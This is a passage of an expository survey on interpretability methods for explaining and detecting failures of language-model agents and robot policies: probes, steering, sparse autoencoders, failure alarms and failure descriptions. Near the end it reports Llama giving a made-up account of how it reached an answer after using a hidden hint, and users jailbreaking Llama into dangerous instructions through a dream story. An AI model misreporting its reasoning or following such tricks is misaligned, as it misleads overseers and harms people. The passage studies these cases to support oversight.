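Probes that predict an agent's failures need a control for the time step. If a robot arm usually fails late, a probe can predict failure by working out the time step and learning how often runs fail from there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for the same problem in language models by shuffling the real labels only among states at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which states are labelled as successes. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls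 by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were using information besides position.

Researchers can also fit the same probe to the activations of an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. If the probe does equally well there, the concept was easy to recover from the input, and the probe's success doesn't show that the agent learned it. In the arm's case, a white bowl between dark fingers might be enough for the probe to succeed. Shuffled labels don't test for this, but the two controls interact. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the network was untrained, so a control score depends on the network as well as the probe.

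### Concept activation vectors and steering

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers need to connect the concept to the network's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). They collected examples of a concept, such as striped objects, along with random images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing from "not striped" towards "striped".

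They then asked how fast the score for a class, such as "zebra", rises when the activation moves a little way along v. The answer is a directional derivative:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the activation, h(a) is the class score, and ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each number in a. If ∇h(a) is (0.5, 0, −1, 2) and v is (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), then S = 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, and moving the activation by 0.1 along v raises the zebra score by about 0.19. For an agent, h could be the score of an action such as "lift".

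The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is above zero. Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues trained each concept's vector many times, typically 500, against different random images. They kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. The vector also reflects whatever its examples have in common. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because some of the CEOs wore pinstriped suits.

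A directional derivative describes a tiny change, which may be too small to alter what an agent does. Steering makes a larger change by replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and letting the model continue. Random directions of the same size serve as the control, since any large enough change to the activation will disturb a network. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering one language model along a learned direction for correctness shifted its results by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of strength, and only the learned direction had a statistically significant effect.

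Failure to steer is weaker evidence than success, because an overseer who steers with one fixed vector and sees no change may have used the wrong vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the directions that read a concept best were not the ones that steered best. In one model, a direction with an AUROC of only about 0.6 still steered the model. In robot policies, the direction that steers generally depends on the robot's current state, according to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

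The probe's confidence also doesn't predict which cases steering will fix. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, reports a correlation of −0.002 between probe confidence and steering success.

### Web agents that invent page elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to apply all these tests to one agent failure. They studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, recent steps and a list of every available action. The agent had to write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list. Aghzal and colleagues counted an action as invented if it wasn't on the list.

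In 300 runs, the agent took 2,071 actions and invented 32.6% of them. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't in the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Many of the other invented actions likewise used names such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find" that fitted the agent's plan but didn't match the page.

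The researchers trained probes at each of the model's 28 layers, using 1,433 actions for training, 282 for development and 356 for testing, with no run shared between the sets. At the end of the prompt, before the agent had written any tokens, the best probe predicted inventions with an AUROC of 0.80. The signal was much stronger when the agent began to name its chosen page element, but by then it had also written its thought, which may have revealed its plan.

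They then turned the probe's weights into a steering direction towards valid actions. Steering worked best when applied at layer 17 as the agent starts to name the element.

| Steering strength α | Inventions repaired | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| 80 | 0% | 96.9% |

At a strength of 40, and with the original 32.6% rate of invention, steering every action would leave about 9.5% of actions invalid. Roughly half of those would be invented actions that steering failed to repair, and half would be valid actions that it broke. Steering from the end of the prompt was much less effective, repairing at most 41.5% and breaking 10.8%.

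These results are strong for a single direction, but a fresh test could easily give a lower figure than 85.4%. That figure is the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and the percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 invented actions. "Repaired" also means only that the new action was on the list, so an agent that clicks a real but useless link counts as repaired.

Aghzal and colleagues nevertheless call this a partial explanation. One reason is that the direction depends on how the prompt is written. When they presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the probe became much less accurate, and steering with the same vector and strength repaired 58.1% of inventions, down from 85.4%. If the direction represented only "this element is not on the page", how the actions were formatted should have mattered little.

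They also couldn't find the parts of the network responsible. Each layer of the model has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. Earlier work had reduced other hallucinations by strengthening some heads and weakening some blocks. Here, the best of dozens of such combinations tripled the output of all the heads in layer 22 and halved that of the blocks in layers 22 to 24. It repaired 8.9% of inventions and broke 2.4% of valid actions. Adding the heads of layer 27 lowered the repairs to 5.9% and broke 27.6% of valid actions.

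The cause in the prompt was just as hard to identify. In cases where the agent wrote "Search", adding noise to the model's representation of the action list cut the probability of that word to about 0.33, compared with 0.67 when the noise was added to the task description. This shows that the list matters, but not which of its properties leads the agent to invent an action. In half of the steps with valid actions, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history when the list was corrupted. When the researchers deleted the action that the agent had correctly chosen, it invented a replacement only 38% of the time. The original and altered runs also soon reached different pages, so they couldn't be compared step by step.

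An overseer can use the direction to flag invalid actions and partly remedy them, but not to predict which pages will cause them, because the direction represents "invalid action", not a property of the page. A proper failure description would be "The agent invents a search box when it wants to search and the page lists none". However, that description comes from reading what the agent wrote, and nobody has yet tested it by steering.

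Aghzal and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding features without labels, and its features were mostly unrelated to the inventions.

### Directions for success and failure over time

An invented action is wrong as soon as the agent writes it, but other failures build up over a run, and a label for the whole run doesn't show when they began. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled individual steps. They trained their agent, the older language model Llama-2-7B, for two text-based simulations: ScienceWorld, which involves simple experiments, and ALFWorld, which involves household chores.

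To rate a step, they let the agent continue from that point several times and averaged the final rewards. They then compared this rating with the ratings of known successful and failing steps, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose the rating is 0.2. If only 4 of 99 successful steps are rated 0.2 or lower, the step's p-value for success is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If 60 of 99 failing steps are rated 0.2 or higher, its p-value for failure is 0.61. With a threshold of 0.1, the step gets the label "failure" because its p-value for success is below the threshold and its p-value for failure is above it. Under the method's assumptions, at most 10% of successful steps and at most 10% of failing steps get the wrong label.

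Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and time step. For the four layers they report, accuracy in ScienceWorld was 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of task. On new kinds it was 73% to 100%, apart from one result of 50%. In ALFWorld it was 60% to 95%. They suggest that accuracy was higher in ScienceWorld because that environment rewards progress on parts of a task, which makes the step ratings more precise.

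The figures probably overstate how well such probes would work in use. The labelling rule excludes doubtful cases by leaving steps that resemble both groups or neither unlabelled. Some of the test sets look tiny. On new ScienceWorld tasks at step 10, the probe for one layer scored 50% and those for the other three scored 100%, which could be a difference of one or two runs. Accuracy was also nearly perfect at step 2, which is the agent's first real move because it always answers "OK" at step 1 in ScienceWorld. A probe that is so accurate this early may be recognising difficult tasks.

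Steering gave only weak evidence that the agent uses these directions. Kaur and colleagues pushed the activations towards success once, at step 3 in ScienceWorld, and accuracy rose by 1.1%. Three methods that need more computation, such as sampling several attempts and keeping the best, raised it by between 2.8% and 6.8%. Even with a large gain, the overseer would have only the concept "this run is going badly", which helps them decide when to step in but not describe what went wrong.

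### Probing a model that reads about the failure

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave language models transcripts of failed runs by teams of other agents. They probed the models reading the transcripts, rather than the agents that failed, to try to identify the earliest mistake responsible for each failure.

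Zheng and colleagues took the reader's activation at the last token of each step in the transcript and labelled it 1 if human annotators had marked that step as the mistake. The trained probe scores every step of a new transcript, and the step with the highest score is taken to be the mistake. They compared this method with prompting the reader to identify the mistake directly.

| Method | Correct step, short transcripts (about 9 steps) | Correct step, long transcripts (about 29 steps) |
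|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best of three ways of asking | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 7B, grafting | 30.2% | 10.7% |
| Best larger model, asked directly | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Grafting is a method for getting the reader to state what its activations contain. It finds attention heads that usually focus on the mistaken step, combines their votes to choose a step, and pushes the heads that shape the answer towards that step's number. Grafting changes the reader's answers, so it is better evidence than the probe alone that the reader's own information can guide its output. On long transcripts, the gain for Qwen 7B was small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 transcripts, in which case 10.7% would be three correct answers.

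The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on transcripts with the mistakes marked, while the models that answered directly were not. If mistakes tend to occur at certain points in a transcript, the probe could also have learned those positions, and shuffling labels among steps at the same position would help to check this. Larger models still did better than the small readers' probes just by answering the question.

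A reader model's activations can help an overseer find the step to examine, but they are not evidence of what the failed agent computed there. Getting that evidence requires probing the agent itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) probed agents and found that their activations reliably indicated whether a task needed an outside tool, even when the agents made the wrong choice about using one. Beginning the agents' responses with text that matched the probe's prediction gave a better balance of accuracy and efficiency than prompting did.

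## Finding and naming internal features without concept labels

A probe finds only the concepts that someone has thought of and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, from activations alone, a long list of directions that recur in them. People or programs then try to work out what each direction means. Researchers call these directions features, but they are different from the state features in an agent's input.

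### How a sparse autoencoder separates properties

A policy represents more properties than a layer has neurons, so each neuron's output reflects several properties, and each property is spread over several neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers but the policy tracks three properties. The activation is (1, 0) when the gripper is near the bowl, (−0.6, 0.8) when the gripper holds the bowl, and (−0.6, −0.8) when the arm is moving down. The first number is −0.6 in the last two cases, so it doesn't distinguish them, and the second number is no better as a sign of any one property. The three directions separate the properties as long as few are present at once.

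A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into one strength per feature:

α(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

W holds a row of weights for each feature, b holds an offset for each, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. It multiplies each feature's direction uᵢ by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant c:

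x̂ = c + Σ αᵢ(x) uᵢ

Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ(x)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes the network to use few features at a time.

In the toy layer, take x = (−1.2, 1.6), which is the "holds the bowl" direction at strength 2. If the rows of W are the three directions and the offsets and c are zero, the encoder computes −1.2, 2 and −0.56, and ReLU gives strengths of 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then rebuilds x exactly, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. Strengths of 1.2, 3 and 1 would also rebuild x exactly, but the loss would be 0.52, so the penalty favours the version with one property over the version with three.

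This is why one feature may follow one property, but training doesn't guarantee it. A feature that covers two properties that always occur together could keep the loss just as low. In practice, autoencoders also miss part of the activations. Ahmed and colleagues fitted 16,384 features to a layer of 4,096 numbers in OpenVLA, an open robot policy with seven billion parameters. About fifty features were active at a time, and on one set of tasks the features failed to account for about a fifth of the variation in the activations. An overseer who reads only the features can't see what the policy does with that fifth.

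The fitting uses no labels for concepts or run outcomes. Naming a feature is a separate step, in which a person or a language model usually looks at the inputs where the feature is strongest and writes down what they have in common.

### A feature labelled "cryptographic keys"

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) show how a feature's automatic label can mislead. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model got 61 wrong. They then used a public autoencoder with 24,576 automatically labeled features to look for features that differed between failures and successes.

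The strongest was feature 17,491, whose average strength was 10.28 in failures and 0.18 in successes. Its label was about cryptographic keys, but it fired on the everyday phrase "the keys", and no sentence mentioned encryption. The label could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that ideas about encryption interfere with GPT-2's choice of name. Keys were one of eight objects that people handed over in the sentences. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with keys and on only 19 of the other 255.

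Moghadasi and Ghaderi then checked whether the feature caused the failures. When they removed it from the activations, the number of correct answers on the keys sentences fell from three to two instead of rising. Removing one feature at one layer doesn't rule out a cause spread over several features or located earlier in the network. The choice of feature was also unstable. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the keys sentences in each of five random sets, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one set.

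The features also did not improve prediction. The hundred strongest predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.927, against 0.929 for the raw activation. They were useful because they led the researchers to the word "keys". The useful failure description, "GPT-2 fails when the object is 'the keys'", has a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.69 on the original sentences. It describes the input, so anyone can check it without looking inside the model.

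### Naming features by a fixed rule

Ahmed and colleagues try to avoid such mistakes by fixing the set of possible names before they look at any feature. They illustrate their method, MIND, with a robot arm that has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. In a failed run, the gripper closes short of the bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy made an error in locating the bowl or in timing the grip.

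The first step is to fit an autoencoder to activations from successful and failed runs. The policy computes a separate activation for each patch of the camera image, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action. The autoencoder processes these activations one at a time, so where a feature activates helps to show what it represents.

MIND then names the features, using labels for the first time. The possible names include states, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decisions, such as "the gripper closes next". The simulator provides their true values for every frame. On frames not used for fitting, MIND measures each feature's precision and recall as an indicator of each concept.

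A feature can be given a name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fired at least 50 times. If several names qualify, the one with the highest recall is used. For example, suppose the gripper is about to close in 1,000 cases, and a feature fires 200 times, including in 190 of those cases. Precision is 190/200 = 0.95 and recall is 190/1,000 = 0.19, so the feature can be named "the gripper closes next".

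The name then has to pass the same test on held-out runs. The firings must come from at least five runs, with no run supplying more than half of them. This would catch a name that depended on one unusual scene.

The recall threshold is low, so a feature named "the bowl is grasped" may be inactive 95% of the time that the bowl is grasped. When the feature is active, the bowl is probably in the gripper. Unless many features share the name, though, an inactive feature is only weak evidence that the bowl isn't grasped.

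### From features to an alarm and a note

For features named after decisions, Ahmed and colleagues also test whether the feature affects what the policy does. They steer the policy by clamping the feature, which means holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength throughout a run, and check whether the arm moves as they would expect from the name. They don't run this test on features named after states, such as "the gripper is near the bowl", so those names describe only what the feature correlates with.

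The alarm uses five numbers for each named feature: whether the feature is active now, the fractions of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it has recently switched on and off. A linear model computes a risk score s as the weighted sum of these numbers, with weight wⱼ for each number zⱼ. The model learns the weights from frames of successful runs and from frames of failed runs after they began to go wrong. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames.

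Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into contributions:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here s̄ and z̄ⱼ are the averages for successful runs. Suppose the bowl-grasped feature is active in an average of 60% of the last 64 frames in successful runs, but in none of them in the current run. If its weight is −2, this adds −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2 to the risk. MIND adds up the contributions of all features with the same name to find the concepts most responsible for the alarm.

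In the failed bowl run, the main contributors are "the gripper closes next", which is active while "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, and "the bowl is grasped", which never becomes active. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turns this record into a short note without access to images. The diagnosis is that the policy selected the action of closing the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach.

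### How well the alarm and the note work

On OpenVLA, each autoencoder produced 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features whose names passed the test on unseen starting positions. Individual neurons, random directions and an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of the policy produced none.

Clamping worked for twelve of fourteen motion concepts, counting the same movement separately for each set of tasks. For those twelve, it raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. The effect was weaker for the other two, both downward movements. Clamping other features or adding random directions changed little. This is good evidence that the policy acts through these features.

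On π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, clamping had the reverse effect. Clamping a feature named for movement in the +x direction lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Probes trained with labels showed the same reversal, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to their naming rule. An overseer can still use the name to predict the movement when the feature fires, but strengthening the feature would reduce that movement.

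On π0.5, the named features had an AUROC of 0.991 and the full activation had 0.988, a difference well within the margin of error. The test used 77 failures and 88 successes in simulation, after the researchers had moved and turned objects to make the tasks harder. The named features did catch 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, compared with 95% and 6% for the full activation. However, this monitor used decision trees instead of the linear alarm, so the exact split into concepts doesn't apply to it. On OpenVLA, the linear alarm scored between 0.89 and 1.00 and roughly matched the full activation.

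On a real robot running π0.5, AUROC was 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, with intervals that include chance. The full activation did no better than chance either. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to learn from.

The notes are the weak point, giving the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. On the real robot, they were right for 3 of 8 stove failures, excluding three in which the hand hid the lid. That result required cutting the record down to the best feature for each concept; with the full record, only one note was right. A mechanical rule applied to the same records did about as well as the language model, so better writing would not have helped much. One common error was confusing a lid the robot never grasped with one it failed to place, because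 features for holding the lid fired briefly when the hand was empty.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of task phases among their concepts, but the features may also miss things the policy represents. On the real robot, probes could read every listed concept accurately, but only some had a named feature. A note that the policy "never represented" a grasp may therefore mean only that no named feature picked it up.

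### Features that fire in only a few runs

A feature is most useful to an overseer if it keeps its meaning in new scenes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that most features of robot policies probably don't. They identified a pattern in 95 of the 120 features they sampled from π0.5 and OpenVLA, but the pattern was often just one scene or one recorded demonstration. They call such features memorised.

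To sort thousands of features, they trained a classifier on 30 that they had labelled by hand. For policies trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, it computes

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where σ is the logistic function. In runs where the feature appears, o is the average number of times it switches on, a is its average peak strength and r is the share of the run that each activation lasts. The remaining term, c, is the share of all runs in which it appears. With a peak of 1, a feature that appears in 90% of runs, switches on three times and lasts for a tenth of the run each time gets a probability of 0.97. One that appears in 2% of runs, switches on once and lasts for 80% of the run gets 0.11.

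By this measure, 97% of π0.5's features were memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89% after training on DROID, a more varied set of real robot data. For OpenVLA the figure was 99.6%. The exact numbers depend on a small training set of clear-cut features, since Swann and colleagues left out ambiguous ones. The formula also treats rarity as a sign of memorisation. A feature for an event that happens once in a fifth of runs, as a common failure might, would score about 0.19. The researchers computed these statistics on the training demonstrations, which don't include the policy's own failures.

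Some of the general features did have clear effects. One was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When Swann and colleagues strengthened this feature, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying objects made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. But many other features with clean activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects.

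Ahmed and colleagues reply that the high share of memorised features results from Swann and colleagues' procedure. They say that Swann and colleagues averaged the activations from all positions in a frame before fitting the autoencoder, and relied on people to name features without testing the names on other runs. MIND keeps the positions separate and tests the names.

The reply shows that useful general features exist, but not that they are common. In each of MIND's OpenVLA autoencoders, at most 59 of the 16,384 features (under 0.4%) kept their names on unseen starting positions. Swann and colleagues classed 0.45% of OpenVLA's features as general, though their test was different, and a feature outside MIND's list of names could still be general. General features could be rare and still useful, since a monitor may need only a few dozen reliable ones, but an overseer who picks a feature at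 random will probably get one tied to a particular scene.

### Warnings before the point of no return

An alarm is of little use if the robot can no longer recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured this in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* by running OpenVLA 50 times on each of ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. About 52% of the 500 runs succeeded, and the rest reached the 520-step limit.

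For each held-out failure, the researchers restored saved simulator states and ran the policy four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the first tested state after which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%, which with four runs per state means that every run fails from then on.

One predictor used the average strength of each of an autoencoder's 2,048 features over the last 40 steps. Before the point of no return, it separated future failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for raw activations, but the intervals overlap widely. Overseers using it would have to choose between late warnings and frequent false alarms.

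| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Much of the predictor's success may also come from recognising the task. Success rates ranged from 12% for the two moka pots to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Given these rates, a score based only on the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 runs. This isn't strictly comparable with the predictor's 0.71, which comes from only 25 failures and from successes at matching times. But Rogers and colleagues compared their predictor with a rule that always guesses the more common outcome, which is a much weaker test. Comparing runs within each task would show how much information the features carry about the run itself.

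The point of no return is approximate too, because four continuations give only a coarse estimate. Late in a run, continuations may fail only because time runs out, so the researchers left out points after step 420. The estimate is also specific to the OpenVLA policy, and a person could often rescue a run that OpenVLA could not.

### Testing generated descriptions on new clips

Rogers and colleagues also tried to describe what individual features respond to. For each feature, they took the 30 runs in which it was strongest and counted how many failed. For feature 480, 29 of the 30 failed, and these runs came from four different tasks. Feature 850 also had 29 failures, but all 30 of its runs came from one task. Its description refers to the two moka pots in that task, which OpenVLA fails 88% of the time anyway.

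They then found the moment in each run when the feature rose most sharply and stayed high. They gave a vision-language model clips of three such moments and one successful run, and it generated a description of the behaviour. For feature 480 in one task, the description was of the arm moving from the stove towards the moka pot's handle without holding the pot.

Detection scoring tests these descriptions. Using only the description, a second model scores how likely each new clip is to activate the feature. If the description is accurate, clips that do activate it get higher scores than the others. Across 12 feature-task pairs and 261 clips, the descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.76. Descriptions taken from other features scored 0.58, so part of the 0.76 came from generic statements about the task.

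A plausible description can score poorly. The model described feature 850 as an open gripper approaching the middle moka pot before grasping it, but this description scored 0.42, which is below chance. A description of another feature scored 0.95 on the same clips. With about 24 clips per pair, individual scores could be off by 0.2 either way, and Rogers and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis. Other descriptions were accurate but not specific. One about placing a book in the caddy scored 0.97, but the description substituted for it scored 0.92.

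Detection scoring also does not measure whether the described behaviour leads to failure. Of the six descriptions of failure-linked features, the vision-language model classified only two as early signs of failure, three as ordinary progress on the task, and one as unclear. The meaning of feature 480 also changed between tasks, from a stalled grasp of a moka pot to a mug held near an open microwave.

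### Fitting features to failures

If features found without labels separate failures poorly, researchers can use failure labels to adjust them. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did this in *FailSAE* for CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text. They first fitted an ordinary autoencoder with 49,152 features. Then they kept it fixed and trained a predictor to tell correct answers from three kinds of error: errors on ordinary images, corrupted images and images altered by an attacker. Finally, they trained the autoencoder and the predictor together.

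| Input to the failure predictor | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| Features fitted without failure labels | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| Features refitted with failure labels | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

The columns are three standard image datasets. Most of the gain came from the last stage. The raw activations had no comparable retraining stage, so the table doesn't show how much of that gain depends on using sparse features.

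The refitted features were also somewhat easier to interpret. Among the 5% of features with the highest average strength, people found a consistent kind of object in 25.5%, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary autoencoder.

Ma and colleagues then compared the 1,000 features most often active in correct answers with the 1,000 most often active in errors. The first group contained 703 features specific to a few classes of object, while the group for errors on ordinary images contained 586. Features shared across many classes, often related to style, made up the difference. This describes a change inside CLIP, but an overseer can't tell from a photograph that it will activate few class-specific features. Individual features are more helpful. In one example, CLIP mistook a truck for a car, and switching off features associated with cars changed its answer to "truck".

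### Asking questions about a model's activations

A list of active features can be hard to read even if each one has a good name. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer questions about another from such a list. Their encoder reduces each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. The decoder, a modified copy of Llama, receives only those concepts and a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?"

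The first stage of training needs no concept labels. The researchers split passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. The encoder therefore learns to keep whatever helps predict the following text. In the second stage, only the decoder is trained, and it learns to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor its output to a particular answer.

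In one test, researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually made up a clever calculation. The decoder's output revealed the hint much more often. The best results came from a version that let the decoder read the full activations without going through the 16 concepts, but its answers are harder to check because nobody can trace them to a short list of concepts.

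In another test, users tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions as part of a story about a dream. When asked what the assistant was thinking about, the decoder limited to 16 concepts identified the harmful request 50% of the time, and the other methods less than 30%. With a more complicated trick, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out information it needed.

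The concepts still need names, which Huang and colleagues generated automatically from the text that activated each concept most. Some of these names are poor descriptions. For example, when Llama inferred that a user was male, the relevant concepts included ones described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". More training text made the concepts easier to describe, but the improvement levelled off at around 100 million tokens. By then, an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 50 active features had overtaken them on this measure.

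A vague concept description can also seem to confirm a surprising answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, its refusals usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. The same description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept being active is weak evidence that legal concerns caused the refusal. Checking how often the concept is active when Llama answers harmless questions would be a useful control.

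The evidence is better for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which ideas other than numbers Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Dates could explain the error because 9/11 comes after 9/9. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected such errors, which supports a causal role that the list of active concepts could only suggest.

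## Writing failure descriptions from recorded behaviour

An overseer often has no access to an agent's activations, for instance because the company that built it sells only the use of the model. The overseer can still record what the agent observed and did, and a language model can turn those records into failure descriptions. The work usually has four steps:

1. Collect failed runs.
2. Group the runs that seem to go wrong in the same way.
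3. Have a language model state what the runs in each group share.
4. Check the statement against near misses, which are runs that look similar but succeeded or went wrong in a different way.

Without the fourth step, a description can easily name the wrong cause. Suppose a robot arm drops three transparent bowls, all approached from the left. A model that reads only these runs could attribute the failures to either the material or the direction. One successful run with a steel bowl approached from the left is evidence against the direction. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding errors in language models' answers, includes this comparison. For each group of failures, the model that writes the description receives the most typical failures, along with failures at the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar case that the tested model got right.

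### Fixed lists and induced descriptions

A simpler option is to list failure types in advance and assign each failed run to one. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) made such a list from 142 failed runs by language-model agents that handled flight bookings, shop orders, files, sales data and medical records. The list has six types, including failing to find necessary information, breaking a rule of the domain and running out of steps.

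They divided each task into subtasks and labelled the first one that failed, because one label for a whole task leaves out too much detail. An agent may "retrieve the wrong information" because it misread a tool's output, never looked up a record or misunderstood the request, and each cause needs a different fix. For five of the six types, they proposed a change to the agent's surroundings, such as having ordinary software do the ranking and rule-checking. The changes raised success rates by 6.7% to 12.5% on average.

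Using a fixed list of failure types makes agents comparable. Failures to gather information made up 30%, 27% and 29% of the total for the three models that Song and colleagues studied. The same list can be applied to successful runs. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model check runs against a fixed rubric without knowing how they ended. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This is only a correlation, since hard tasks may cause both the lost tracking and the failure, but examining failed runs alone would not show even a correlation. Chaduvula and colleagues also tried attribution scores, which identified the problems associated with failure in general but not the one that occurred in a particular run.

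Sorting failures into a fixed list of categories loses detail. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 961 agent failures first into eight fixed categories and separately into groups induced from the failures themselves. The "incomplete" category held 264 failures from 163 different induced groups. Among them were agents that had planned an action without taking it and agents that had done the work but never delivered the file. But the median induced group contained just one failure, so many of the finer distinctions may describe failures that won't recur.

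Some researchers derive a list of failure categories from recorded runs and then keep the list fixed. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, a language model described the earliest clear mistake in each failed run in its own words. People then reviewed clusters of these descriptions and wrote criteria for what each category includes and excludes, and a language model sorted the mistakes into the categories. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) similarly clustered 700 descriptions of failed conversations between agents. The researchers barred the model that named the 16 clusters from using words such as "verify", "share" or "communicate", which would have fitted almost any of them. They then used the clusters to design four fixed checks, which they compared with the judgments of three experts.

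### Choosing sentences for an image model's errors

Much of this approach was first worked out on image models. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) started with a large set of sentences and selected those that describe the images on which a model does badly. In one test, the model had been trained to label the parts of street scenes in clear daylight and was then run on scenes at night and in bad weather.

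They first split the images into hard and easy ones according to the model's confidence. Open-CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, then placed every image and every sentence in one space, where a sentence lies close to the images it fits. They clustered the hard and easy images separately and compared each hard cluster with the nearest easy one, which usually shows similar content. One version of the method gives each sentence s the score

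d(s) = cos(s, h) − cos(s, e)

where h and e are the centres of the hard and easy clusters, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The sentences with the highest scores become the description. Here is an invented example:

| Sentence | Similarity to hard cluster | Similarity to nearest easy cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a street with cars" | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
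| "taken at night" | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| "a tunnel" | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

"A street with cars" fits the hard images best but fits the easy ones just as well, so the method picks "a tunnel".

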